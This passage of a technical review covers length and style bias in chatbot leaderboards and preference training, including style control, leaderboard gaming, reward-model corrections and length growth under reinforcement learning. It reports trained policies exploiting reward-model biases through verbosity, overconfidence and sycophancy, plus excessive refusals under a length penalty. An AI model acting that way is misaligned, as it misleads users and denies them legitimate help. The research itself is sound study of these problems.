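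### Comparisons within a conversation

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard with style control built into its published ranking from the start. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected the votes in its own chat application, which occasionally offered users a comparison between the model they were already talking to and a hidden competitor. Casual users, who made fewer than 20 comparisons each, cast about 95% of the votes.

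These users also favored long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The regression controls for differences in token count, markdown elements and loading time. Together, these controls moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

Some formatting differences came from how developers' APIs delivered the text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently format their answers in markdown when Scale called them through the API, and they tended to rank lower. Controlling only for markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth, but with all the controls it was ninth again.

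Answers that took longer to load won more often. Scale suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor the regression doesn't include could explain the pattern.

Answer quality is one likely confounder when an evaluation controls for loading time. Scale tested Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The thinking versions were usually slower, and they also won more often on difficult prompts. When Scale controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. This control may have removed some credit for better answers, along with any advantage from the delay itself.

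### What leaderboards do by default

Chatbot Arena initially offered style control as an option. A copy of its leaderboard from early 2025 on Hugging Face lists the style-controlled rank in a separate column. Grok-3 ranked first without style control and third with it.

The site, now called Arena, appears to have since made style control the default for text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes in August 2025 that the search leaderboard would default to an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking because style has different effects there, which implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. The changelog begins in July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so the switch probably happened earlier. The 2026 version of Arena's *FAQ* also describes style control as part of the rating system.

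Arena has extended the same regression to biases unrelated to writing style. In March 2026, it began converting 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. The resulting votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression.

In June 2026, it also introduced a leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Besides votes, the ranking uses signals from users' behavior, such as whether they download a file or have to ask again.

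### Credit that the controls can remove

Style control can penalize good answers because the votes are observational, as LMSYS and Chen and colleagues acknowledge. LMSYS gives the example of a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning question. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better, but the regression includes only the length.

Suppose voters don't care about length but like to see the steps, so that an answer with steps beats an otherwise equal one 62% of the time. Suppose also that the steps make an answer one unit longer, and that answers differ in length for no other reason. The regression would then estimate a length coefficient of 0.5, although length itself has no effect. A model that always wrote out its steps would get no credit for them, even though voters valued them, because its style-controlled win rate against an otherwise equal model that never did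 so would be 50%.

Style control can also correct too little for length. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, their longest answers will often be their worst. Voters would reject many of these answers for their poor quality, which would make the length coefficient too small and leave some of the length bias in the ranking.

Controlling for more features doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A regression that controlled for the number of examples in an answer would remove the advantage of helpful examples along with the advantage of padding. Which features count as style is partly a matter of judgment, as LMSYS says of its own choice.

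The coefficients are also averages over all voters and prompts. People might prefer a long answer when they ask for a travel plan and a short one when they ask to convert ounces to grams, but a single length coefficient can't reflect both preferences. For a model that people use mostly for one kind of request, the correction could be too large or too small.

A randomized experiment with counterfactual pairs would give better evidence. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown, but the 2025 sentiment study was still observational.

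### Gaming the leaderboards

Developers can still gain votes through features that a leaderboard doesn't control for. Until April 2025, for example, a more enthusiastic tone could improve a model's position without any correction. The features currently controlled for also don't directly measure humor or flattery.

Soon after Meta released Llama 4, users raised questions about its Arena results. The leaderboard had listed a variant called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model optimized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, began testing the downloadable version, and changed its policies.

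The problem was that leaderboard readers could mistake the customized variant's score for that of the model they could download. Customizing a model to please voters was not unusual in itself, since preference training is a normal part of building a chatbot.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies had privately tested models on Arena and published only selected scores. Makers of proprietary models also had more access to Arena's data than makers of open ones, which made it easier to overfit their models to the leaderboard.

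When a company tests several variants of a model on a leaderboard and reports only the best score, that score is inflated even if the variants are equally good. With ten equally good variants and a random error in each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. If the variants do differ, choosing the winner works like best-of-$n$ sampling, with whole models in place of answers and voters in place of the reward model. The released model is then more likely to have any style that voters like and the leaderboard doesn't control for.

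Under its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still allows companies to test several unreleased variants and shares conversations from those tests with them. But if a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

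New votes can correct for a lucky test result, but they don't remove the advantage of tuning a model to voters' tastes. Scale's policies for SEAL Showdown give developers less data to tune on. The public leaderboard includes only publicly available models. Scale doesn't share the preference data behind the rankings with outsiders, and it waits at least 60 days before sharing similar data.

Automatic benchmarks can be even easier to exploit. Researchers have obtained high win rates on them by submitting the same text in answer to every question.

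## Corrections in training and what they displace

Leaderboard corrections change a model's score but not how it writes. To make the model less wordy, developers have to change what training rewards. Singhal and colleagues tried length penalties and balanced data, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterexample pairs, and several groups modified the DPO loss. Developers with an explicit reward model can also change how they train it, adjust its scores afterwards, or change the reward during reinforcement learning.

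### Giving length its own score

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). During training, the sum of the two has to predict the raters' choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. An extra term steers the influence of length into $r_L$:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \text{len})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{len})$$

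Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score's correlation with length is 0 and the length score's is 1. Another term keeps the two scores from using the same direction in the model's internal representation. The developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

This reward model was trained on 22,065 human comparisons of assistant answers. The rank correlation between its rewards and answer length (Kendall's tau) was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%, but still depended heavily on which answer was longer.

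| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scores | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these accuracies imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer about 78% of the time. The two-score model chose it about 73% of the time, still more often than the raters did. This is probably because the training term measures the correlation between reward and length across answers to many prompts, while a preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across prompts and still favor the longer answer in most pairs.

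To test the effect on policies, *ODIN* trained many of them under different settings and compared the best GPT-4 scores at each average response length. From 210 tokens upward, policies trained on the quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward, with or without a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred the quality-score policies to length-penalized ones with responses of similar length.

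Other groups have had mixed results with the method, according to a survey in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Bu and colleagues used it to train a policy on WebGPT data. Compared with a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, this policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, but its answers were a fifth shorter, which seems worth the small loss. In a test by Kim and colleagues, the method lowered the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%. That is also below the SFT model's 17.0%, so the training run itself may have failed.

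Removing length from the reward can hurt when people want a longer answer. On prompts where annotators favored the longer response, Bu and colleagues found that both the two-score method and balanced data more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. They proposed keeping the length score but weighting it according to the prompt, so that a travel plan could still earn credit for length while an answer about boiling an egg would earn little. In a single training run, their policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, using 228 tokens per answer instead of 261.

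### Other changes to the reward model's training

A fixed penalty per token assumes that every extra token raises the reward by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the curve-fitting method FiMi-RM in 2025, found that an uncorrected reward model's scores rise with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then flatten. A fixed penalty would therefore remove too little from short answers and too much from long ones. FiMi-RM fits a non-linear curve to the relation between length and reward, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that curve. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that length-controlled win rates rose and answers became shorter in all seven settings Zhao and colleagues tested, while the reward model's accuracy changed by less than one point.

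In 2025, Wang and colleagues started from a causal definition, under which changing only an irrelevant feature of an answer shouldn't change its reward. Ordinary preference data seldom contain two answers that differ only in such a feature. Their method instead adds a penalty to make the reward model treat groups of answers alike even if they differ in that feature. The penalty is based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Treating the groups alike is necessary to meet the causal definition but doesn't guarantee it, since opposite effects could cancel out within a group.

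On film and business reviews, one version of the method reduced the trained policy's reliance on misleading concepts and made its sentiment judgments more accurate. Another version lowered accuracy on the film reviews by up to 21 points. However, some policies trained with an ordinary reward model scored below 50% on the same task, so those runs may have failed for other reasons.

Cai and colleagues (2026) replaced the standard Bradley–Terry model with a response-conditioned version, Rc-BT, to separate length from the rest of the preference. PPO with their reward model produced better policies than PPO with an ordinary one. They also tested the reward model for format bias but did not test whether the trained policy's formatting changed.

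Kim and colleagues changed the data instead, adding counterfactual pairs that differ in length. The length-controlled win rate of a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its answers became shorter. However, their test of the reward model's length bias included only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would have scored perfectly.

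Users can also state the length they want. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained models to follow explicit length instructions. This avoids having to find one correct length for everybody, but most people don't specify a length, so the model still needs a default. Yuan and colleagues also used length instructions to test length-controlled AlpacaEval. When they changed only the requested length, one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%, so the metric had not completely removed the effect of length.

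### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and many developers use one that somebody else trained. Huang and colleagues (2024) showed how to correct its scores using only a collection of answers with their lengths and rewards. For each answer, their method estimates the typical reward for answers of about that length and subtracts it:

$$r'(y) = r(y) - \hat r\big(\text{len}(y)\big)$$

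The curve $\hat r$ comes from locally weighted regression, which fits a separate trend around each length and gives nearby answers the most weight. Subtracting it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. When DPO used preference pairs labeled with the corrected scores instead of the original ones, length-controlled win rates rose by about 7 to 9.5 points. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers in the collection are better, the subtraction removes some of the reward that reflects their quality.

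Fein and colleagues made a correction inside the reward model, using the same technique they applied to hedging. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. They collected concise and verbose correct answers to the same questions, averaged $h$ over each group, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction $p$ that distinguishes verbose answers from concise ones. They then removed the part of each answer's representation that lies along $p$:

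$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If $p$ pointed along the first number in the list, the formula would set that number to zero and leave the others unchanged. The reward model's last layer then computes the score from $h'$ as usual. The correction doesn't require retraining the model or a formula for how reward depends on length.

*Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, compares the two corrections. For each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, five reward models selected the best of 64 answers, with and without each correction. The table shows the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt, then the length-controlled win rate of answers selected with each correction against those selected without it.

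| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected | With direction removed | With length curve subtracted | Win rate: direction removed | Win rate: curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
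| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were measured together. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones that compete in best-of-$n$ sampling, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

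Correcting rewards for length can create a bias against length that wasn't there before. Suppose a reward model gives every answer about eggs 1 point and every travel plan 3 points, whatever its length. The egg answers have about 50 words and the travel plans about 250, so across all the answers, reward rises by about 0.01 points per word. After a developer subtracts that trend, a 300-word travel plan scores half a point less than a 250-word one, although the reward model had rated them equally.

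On grade-school math problems from GSM8K, the subtraction had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favoring longer solutions. This could happen if harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards, because reward would then fall with length, and removing that trend would raise the scores of long solutions.

Removing the direction brought all five correlations on AlpacaEval closer to zero, but the practical benefit was modest. Four win rates were 1.5 to 4.4 points above 50%, the level that would mean no change, and the fifth was 3.8 points below it. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected solutions increased from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the increase came from DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the reward models. Accuracy with the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

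Lamparth and Fein also jointly led the work that introduced the direction method, so this isn't an independent comparison. They used one setting of Huang and colleagues' method for every reward model, as the original implementation did, and tuning that setting might have narrowed the difference.

Some biases don't have a direction that developers can safely remove. When Fein and colleagues tried the same approach on sycophancy, the reward models became less likely to agree with users who were right as well as those who were wrong. The models apparently represented both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

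### Overcorrection

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers by curating the training data. Fein and colleagues tested these models on GSM8K. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution more verbosely, which raised its average length to 477 words.

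A good reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is verbose. DeBERTa could barely tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when both had ordinary lengths, but usually chose the correct one when it was verbose. Several of the newer models instead chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose, so on some problems they scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

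The newer models could reasonably score a padded solution below a concise one. Most of the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment also rejected padding. Fein and colleagues' standard requires only that verbosity not outweigh correctness. The verbose solutions may also have had other faults, since an 8-billion-parameter model that stretches a solution to nearly three times its length could introduce mistakes or confusing steps, which a reward model should penalize.

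Data curation is a plausible cause of the overcorrection, but the researchers didn't compare versions of one reward model trained on curated and uncurated data. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In the AlpacaEval test, the three Skywork models still slightly favored longer answers to the same prompt. Adding a general length bonus to fix the math results would worsen the bias on open-ended questions.

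Removing the verbosity direction narrowed the gaps on GSM8K in both kinds of reward model without reducing accuracy on concise solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more.

Overcorrection can also affect the policy. When Bu and colleagues balanced their training data by length and ran PPO, the average answer shrank to 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.

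### A penalty that made answers shorter and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can also shift a bias from one feature to another, which they call reward bias substitution. Suppose a reward model gives extra points for long answers and for confident ones. If a developer removes the reward for length, the policy can still raise its score by sounding confident. It may even have to drop its hedges to stay short.

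To look for this effect, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a length penalty from its score:

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

At $\lambda = 8$, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. The experiment included four training runs at each of three settings. The resulting models were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. In this experiment, the models also had to state how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be right.

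| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answer gets higher confidence than wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

In the last row, guessing would give 50%.

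With the strongest penalty, the model's answers were 17% shorter than without one, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points. Its MMLU score hardly changed, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty did not reduce TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

The evidence that the bias moved from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Confidence rose by only 4. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't test whether the reward model scored the trained policies' answers higher for confidence, as their explanation requires.

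Refusals could explain some of the lost accuracy, since declining to answer would count as a wrong answer. The researchers didn't count refusals. They think refusals are an unlikely cause, partly because rescaling the model's confidence wouldn't restore its accuracy, but this doesn't rule refusals out.

There was also little length bias to correct in this experiment. Training without a penalty made answers only 6% longer, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256 tokens. The milder penalty returned the average length to about its original level, and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 4 points, which could be due to chance. Performance clearly suffered only when the stronger penalty made answers 11% shorter than they were originally. The size of that loss is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. A control run with an equally strong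 penalty on an unrelated feature would help to show whether penalizing length is especially harmful or whether any strong penalty would do the same harm.

Other experiments support the general idea but differ on which feature takes over. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO with a length penalty. GPT-4's preference for the penalized policies still declined late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, which are closer to overcaution than to overconfidence. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare them with refusals from a policy trained without the penalty.

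A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. But in the GRPO experiment, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Beigi and colleagues found that length and sycophancy rose together when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward either one, so correcting one bias might also reduce the other.

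### Why a fixed test set can miss the difference

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether they improve the true quality of the trained policy's answers and whether they change any other spurious feature, meaning a feature that doesn't itself make answers better. If the other spurious features stay the same, the correction is a success when quality rises and an overcorrection when quality falls. If another spurious feature changes, the result is a contaminated success when quality rises and substitution when it doesn't. A correction can also have no effect on either quality or the other spurious features.

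Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't reliably distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

Their proof uses a reward that is the sum of length, confidence and quality, where only quality matters. The correction removes length. If the features are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, the average of any other feature then changes by

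$$-\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{feature})}{\beta}$$

The change depends on covariances among the starting model's answers, as it does in ordinary preference training, so the same corrected reward model can have different effects on different starting models.

| How longer answers differ in the starting model | Confidence after the correction | Quality after the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
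| Worse, equally confident | Same | Rises | Success |
| Worse, more confident | Falls | Rises | Contaminated success |
| Slightly better, more confident | Falls | Falls slightly | Substitution |
| Better, equally confident | Same | Falls | Overcorrection |

The test set is the same in all four cases, so the corrected reward model gets the same score each time. Adding features or test questions doesn't help, because the outcome depends on answers that aren't in the set.

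In the table's example of substitution, confidence falls, although the informal explanation is that training shifts toward confidence once length is no longer rewarded. The formal definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including an improvement. A length penalty that made a model's answers better, shorter and less flattering would therefore count as a contaminated success.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility result also has a limit. If the test answers come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, a tester can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

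Many tests record only which answer gets the higher score, so they miss changes in the size of the differences. If a correction halves every difference in reward, the rankings stay the same, but the effect on the policy is the same as doubling the KL penalty. The policy will change less during training, and a developer could mistake this for the effect of removing a bias.

A proof that fixed tests can fail doesn't establish how often they fail. Wen and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and measured how well policies performed with each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. A fixed test is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but less useful for choosing between two good ones or checking for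 side effects.

### The survey of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied their classification to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including most of the methods described here. None reported enough evidence to establish success as Lamparth and colleagues define it.

- Five works had at least one setting in which the correction made the policy worse. For two of them, the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 comparison.
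- Twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

This finding is about missing measurements, not how often the corrections failed. Many of the corrections may have worked as intended, and most of these works appeared before anyone had proposed the standard. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy's answers were, although a length penalty can easily discourage hedging.

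Some of the classifications are open to dispute, including that of Park and colleagues' length-regularized DPO, one of the five. On Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.05$, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% at one penalty strength and 44% at another. Park and colleagues described the penalty's effect as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this fall is significant. With 256 comparisons per model, a fall of that size is about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce in a single test. But both falls are measured against the same unpenalized model, so they are not independent, and the changes on dialogue and at other values of $\beta$ were within two standard errors. Each setting also had only one training run.

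### Measuring the trained model

The proposed remedy is to test the policy, not just the reward model. A developer would run best-of-$n$ sampling or a short round of reinforcement learning with the original reward and then with the corrected one, and compare the answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and repeating the test with at least two starting models.

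If quality falls after a correction, one suggestion is to try weaker versions of it. If a developer subtracts only half of the estimated length effect and quality recovers, the original correction was probably too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the correction is probably removing something useful, and weakening it only limits the damage.

This would catch problems that a fixed test misses, and sampling from a model takes little compute compared with training it. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that comparing the two policies is enough to classify the outcome correctly. But the proof assumes that the developer can measure true quality and knows which features are spurious, and these are the hardest parts of the problem.

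Their experiment illustrates the first difficulty. They used TriviaQA accuracy to represent true quality and found a loss, but they would have found none with MMLU accuracy. An open-ended request such as a travel plan has no answer key, and an LLM judge may share the reward model's biases.

Deciding which features are spurious is no easier. The GRPO experiment treats stated confidence as spurious, but a rise in confidence is an improvement if the model previously expressed doubt about correct answers. Length is spurious when the extra words are padding, but not when they add relevant information, such as how altitude changes the boiling time. The classification applies to each feature as a whole, so it can't distinguish these cases.

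It also relies on averages. If a policy became more confident when wrong and less confident when right, its average confidence could stay the same while its statements of confidence became less useful. A developer who checked only average confidence would miss this, but comparing right and wrong answers, as in the GRPO experiment, would reveal it. A policy that passes on length, confidence and sycophancy could still use more bold text or refuse more requests than before, which neither the GRPO experiment nor the recommended minimum covers.

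## Longer reasoning under reinforcement learning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and reinforcement learning can make that working much longer even when no rater sees it. For math and programming problems, developers can replace the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer against a known solution or runs the code against tests. A typical rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length, so raters' preference for long answers can't explain why the working grows.

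### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. They rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags to separate the reasoning from the answer.

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer as it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. At one stage it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering a step, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". They interpret the longer responses as learned deliberation, writing that the model "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time".

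They also attribute the growth solely to the model's own adaptation. But at step 8,200 of 10,400 they doubled the maximum response length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had apparently been holding length down. The jump in accuracy suggests that at least some of the extra reasoning was useful, since a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer can't earn the reward for a correct one.

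Some of the reconsidering also predated reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to the pretrained model from which DeepSeek had made R1-Zero. Its answers already included remarks such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero made such remarks more often, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

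### Dividing by length

Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth comes from how GRPO weights tokens. In a group of $G$ responses to the same question, the advantage of response $y_i$, with reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If half of the responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only a quarter are right, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Leaving out the KL penalty, the loss is

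$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Clipping limits how far a single update can change the token's probability.

The disputed factor is $1/|y_i|$, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token if it has 1,000. For a right response with an advantage of +1, the corresponding values are 0.01 and 0.001. GRPO therefore discourages wrong responses and encourages right ones more strongly when they are short.

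Before clipping takes effect, the update is the same as if the whole response had a reward of $A_i/|y_i|$, its advantage divided by its length. Once an attempt has gone wrong, writing more brings this negative reward closer to zero, so continuing gives a higher reward than stopping.

This doesn't necessarily lengthen responses overall. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so the effects on right and wrong responses would cancel if length were unrelated to correctness and the model couldn't tell a failing attempt from a promising one. The argument is strongest when a model is already stuck and can keep writing.

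PPO's formula contains no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. Experiments that reproduced the growth with PPO therefore don't rule out this explanation.

It is less clear whether the division affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response and doesn't divide by length, although this could be a simplification. Guo and colleagues also mention that PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, while GRPO adds the KL term to the loss. Longer responses therefore accumulate more of the penalty under PPO, which may discourage length.

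### Weighting tokens equally

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each response's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, was trained on competition problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its responses grew as rewards rose in both cases. With GRPO they kept growing even when the reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO restrained this growth. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong responses substantially shorter without hurting accuracy. In theory, it should have the opposite effect on right responses, because removing the division by response length also removes an incentive to keep them short.

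Responses initially grew with both versions, so the length term can't fully explain the growth. Some of the added reasoning may have helped the model find more right answers.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}(\dots)$$

DAPO weights all tokens equally, so in a group with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each token has a weight of 1/1,100. DAPO's developers had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish or repetition, which GRPO's loss barely penalized. They also argue that GRPO learned too little from good long responses. Equal weights strengthen both signals, so the change isn't simply a penalty on length. It made training more stable but raised the AIME score only from 41 to 42. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn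 to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm.

DAPO does penalize length near the limit. A right response earns 1 point and a wrong one −1, and the developers add

$$r_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 points. By default, the developers had penalized any response that the limit cut off, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring those responses during training raised the AIME score from 30 to 36, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. The developers added the changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

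### Growth on problems the model can't solve

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) also trace the growth in length to wrong answers, but they reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that lengthening a response increases the sum over its tokens as well as the divisor. That is true of the loss as a whole, but the update still pushes down each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one, which is what Liu and colleagues' argument requires.

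Fatemi and colleagues' own explanation concerns PPO. PPO passes the final reward back through the response to estimate each token's advantage, and a setting called $\lambda$ determines how quickly the credit fades. At the common value of 0.95, it shrinks by 5% with each token. The token advantages then add up to roughly 20 times the reward, however long the response is. Averaged over $T$ tokens, this gives a loss proportional to

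$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the reward minus the value PPO predicted just before the end. If $R$ is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000.

Length enters this formula only through the averaging, the same division that Liu and colleagues found in PPO implementations. The two disputed explanations are therefore more similar than they seem.

Fatemi and colleagues tested their explanation, that minimizing the loss makes responses longer, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed, so every response received a reward of −0.5. As responses grew longer, the loss fell. The researchers call this direct evidence for their explanation, but their formula predicts a smaller loss for longer responses whatever caused the growth. The growth itself is better evidence. No response was rewarded for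 being right, so the model can't have learned that longer reasoning works.

GRPO instead quickly shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens on four problems the same model couldn't solve. The rewards were identical, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that failure can indirectly improve a model's reasoning. Repeated wrong answers make responses longer, a longer attempt occasionally succeeds, and training then reinforces that attempt. This would explain why length and accuracy often rise together even if the initial push toward length had nothing to do with accuracy.

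Their theory predicts shorter responses on problems the model sometimes solves, so they gave two reasoning models a second phase of PPO training on only eight such problems. The models were versions of Qwen, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Each cell shows the result before and after the second phase.

| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
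|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
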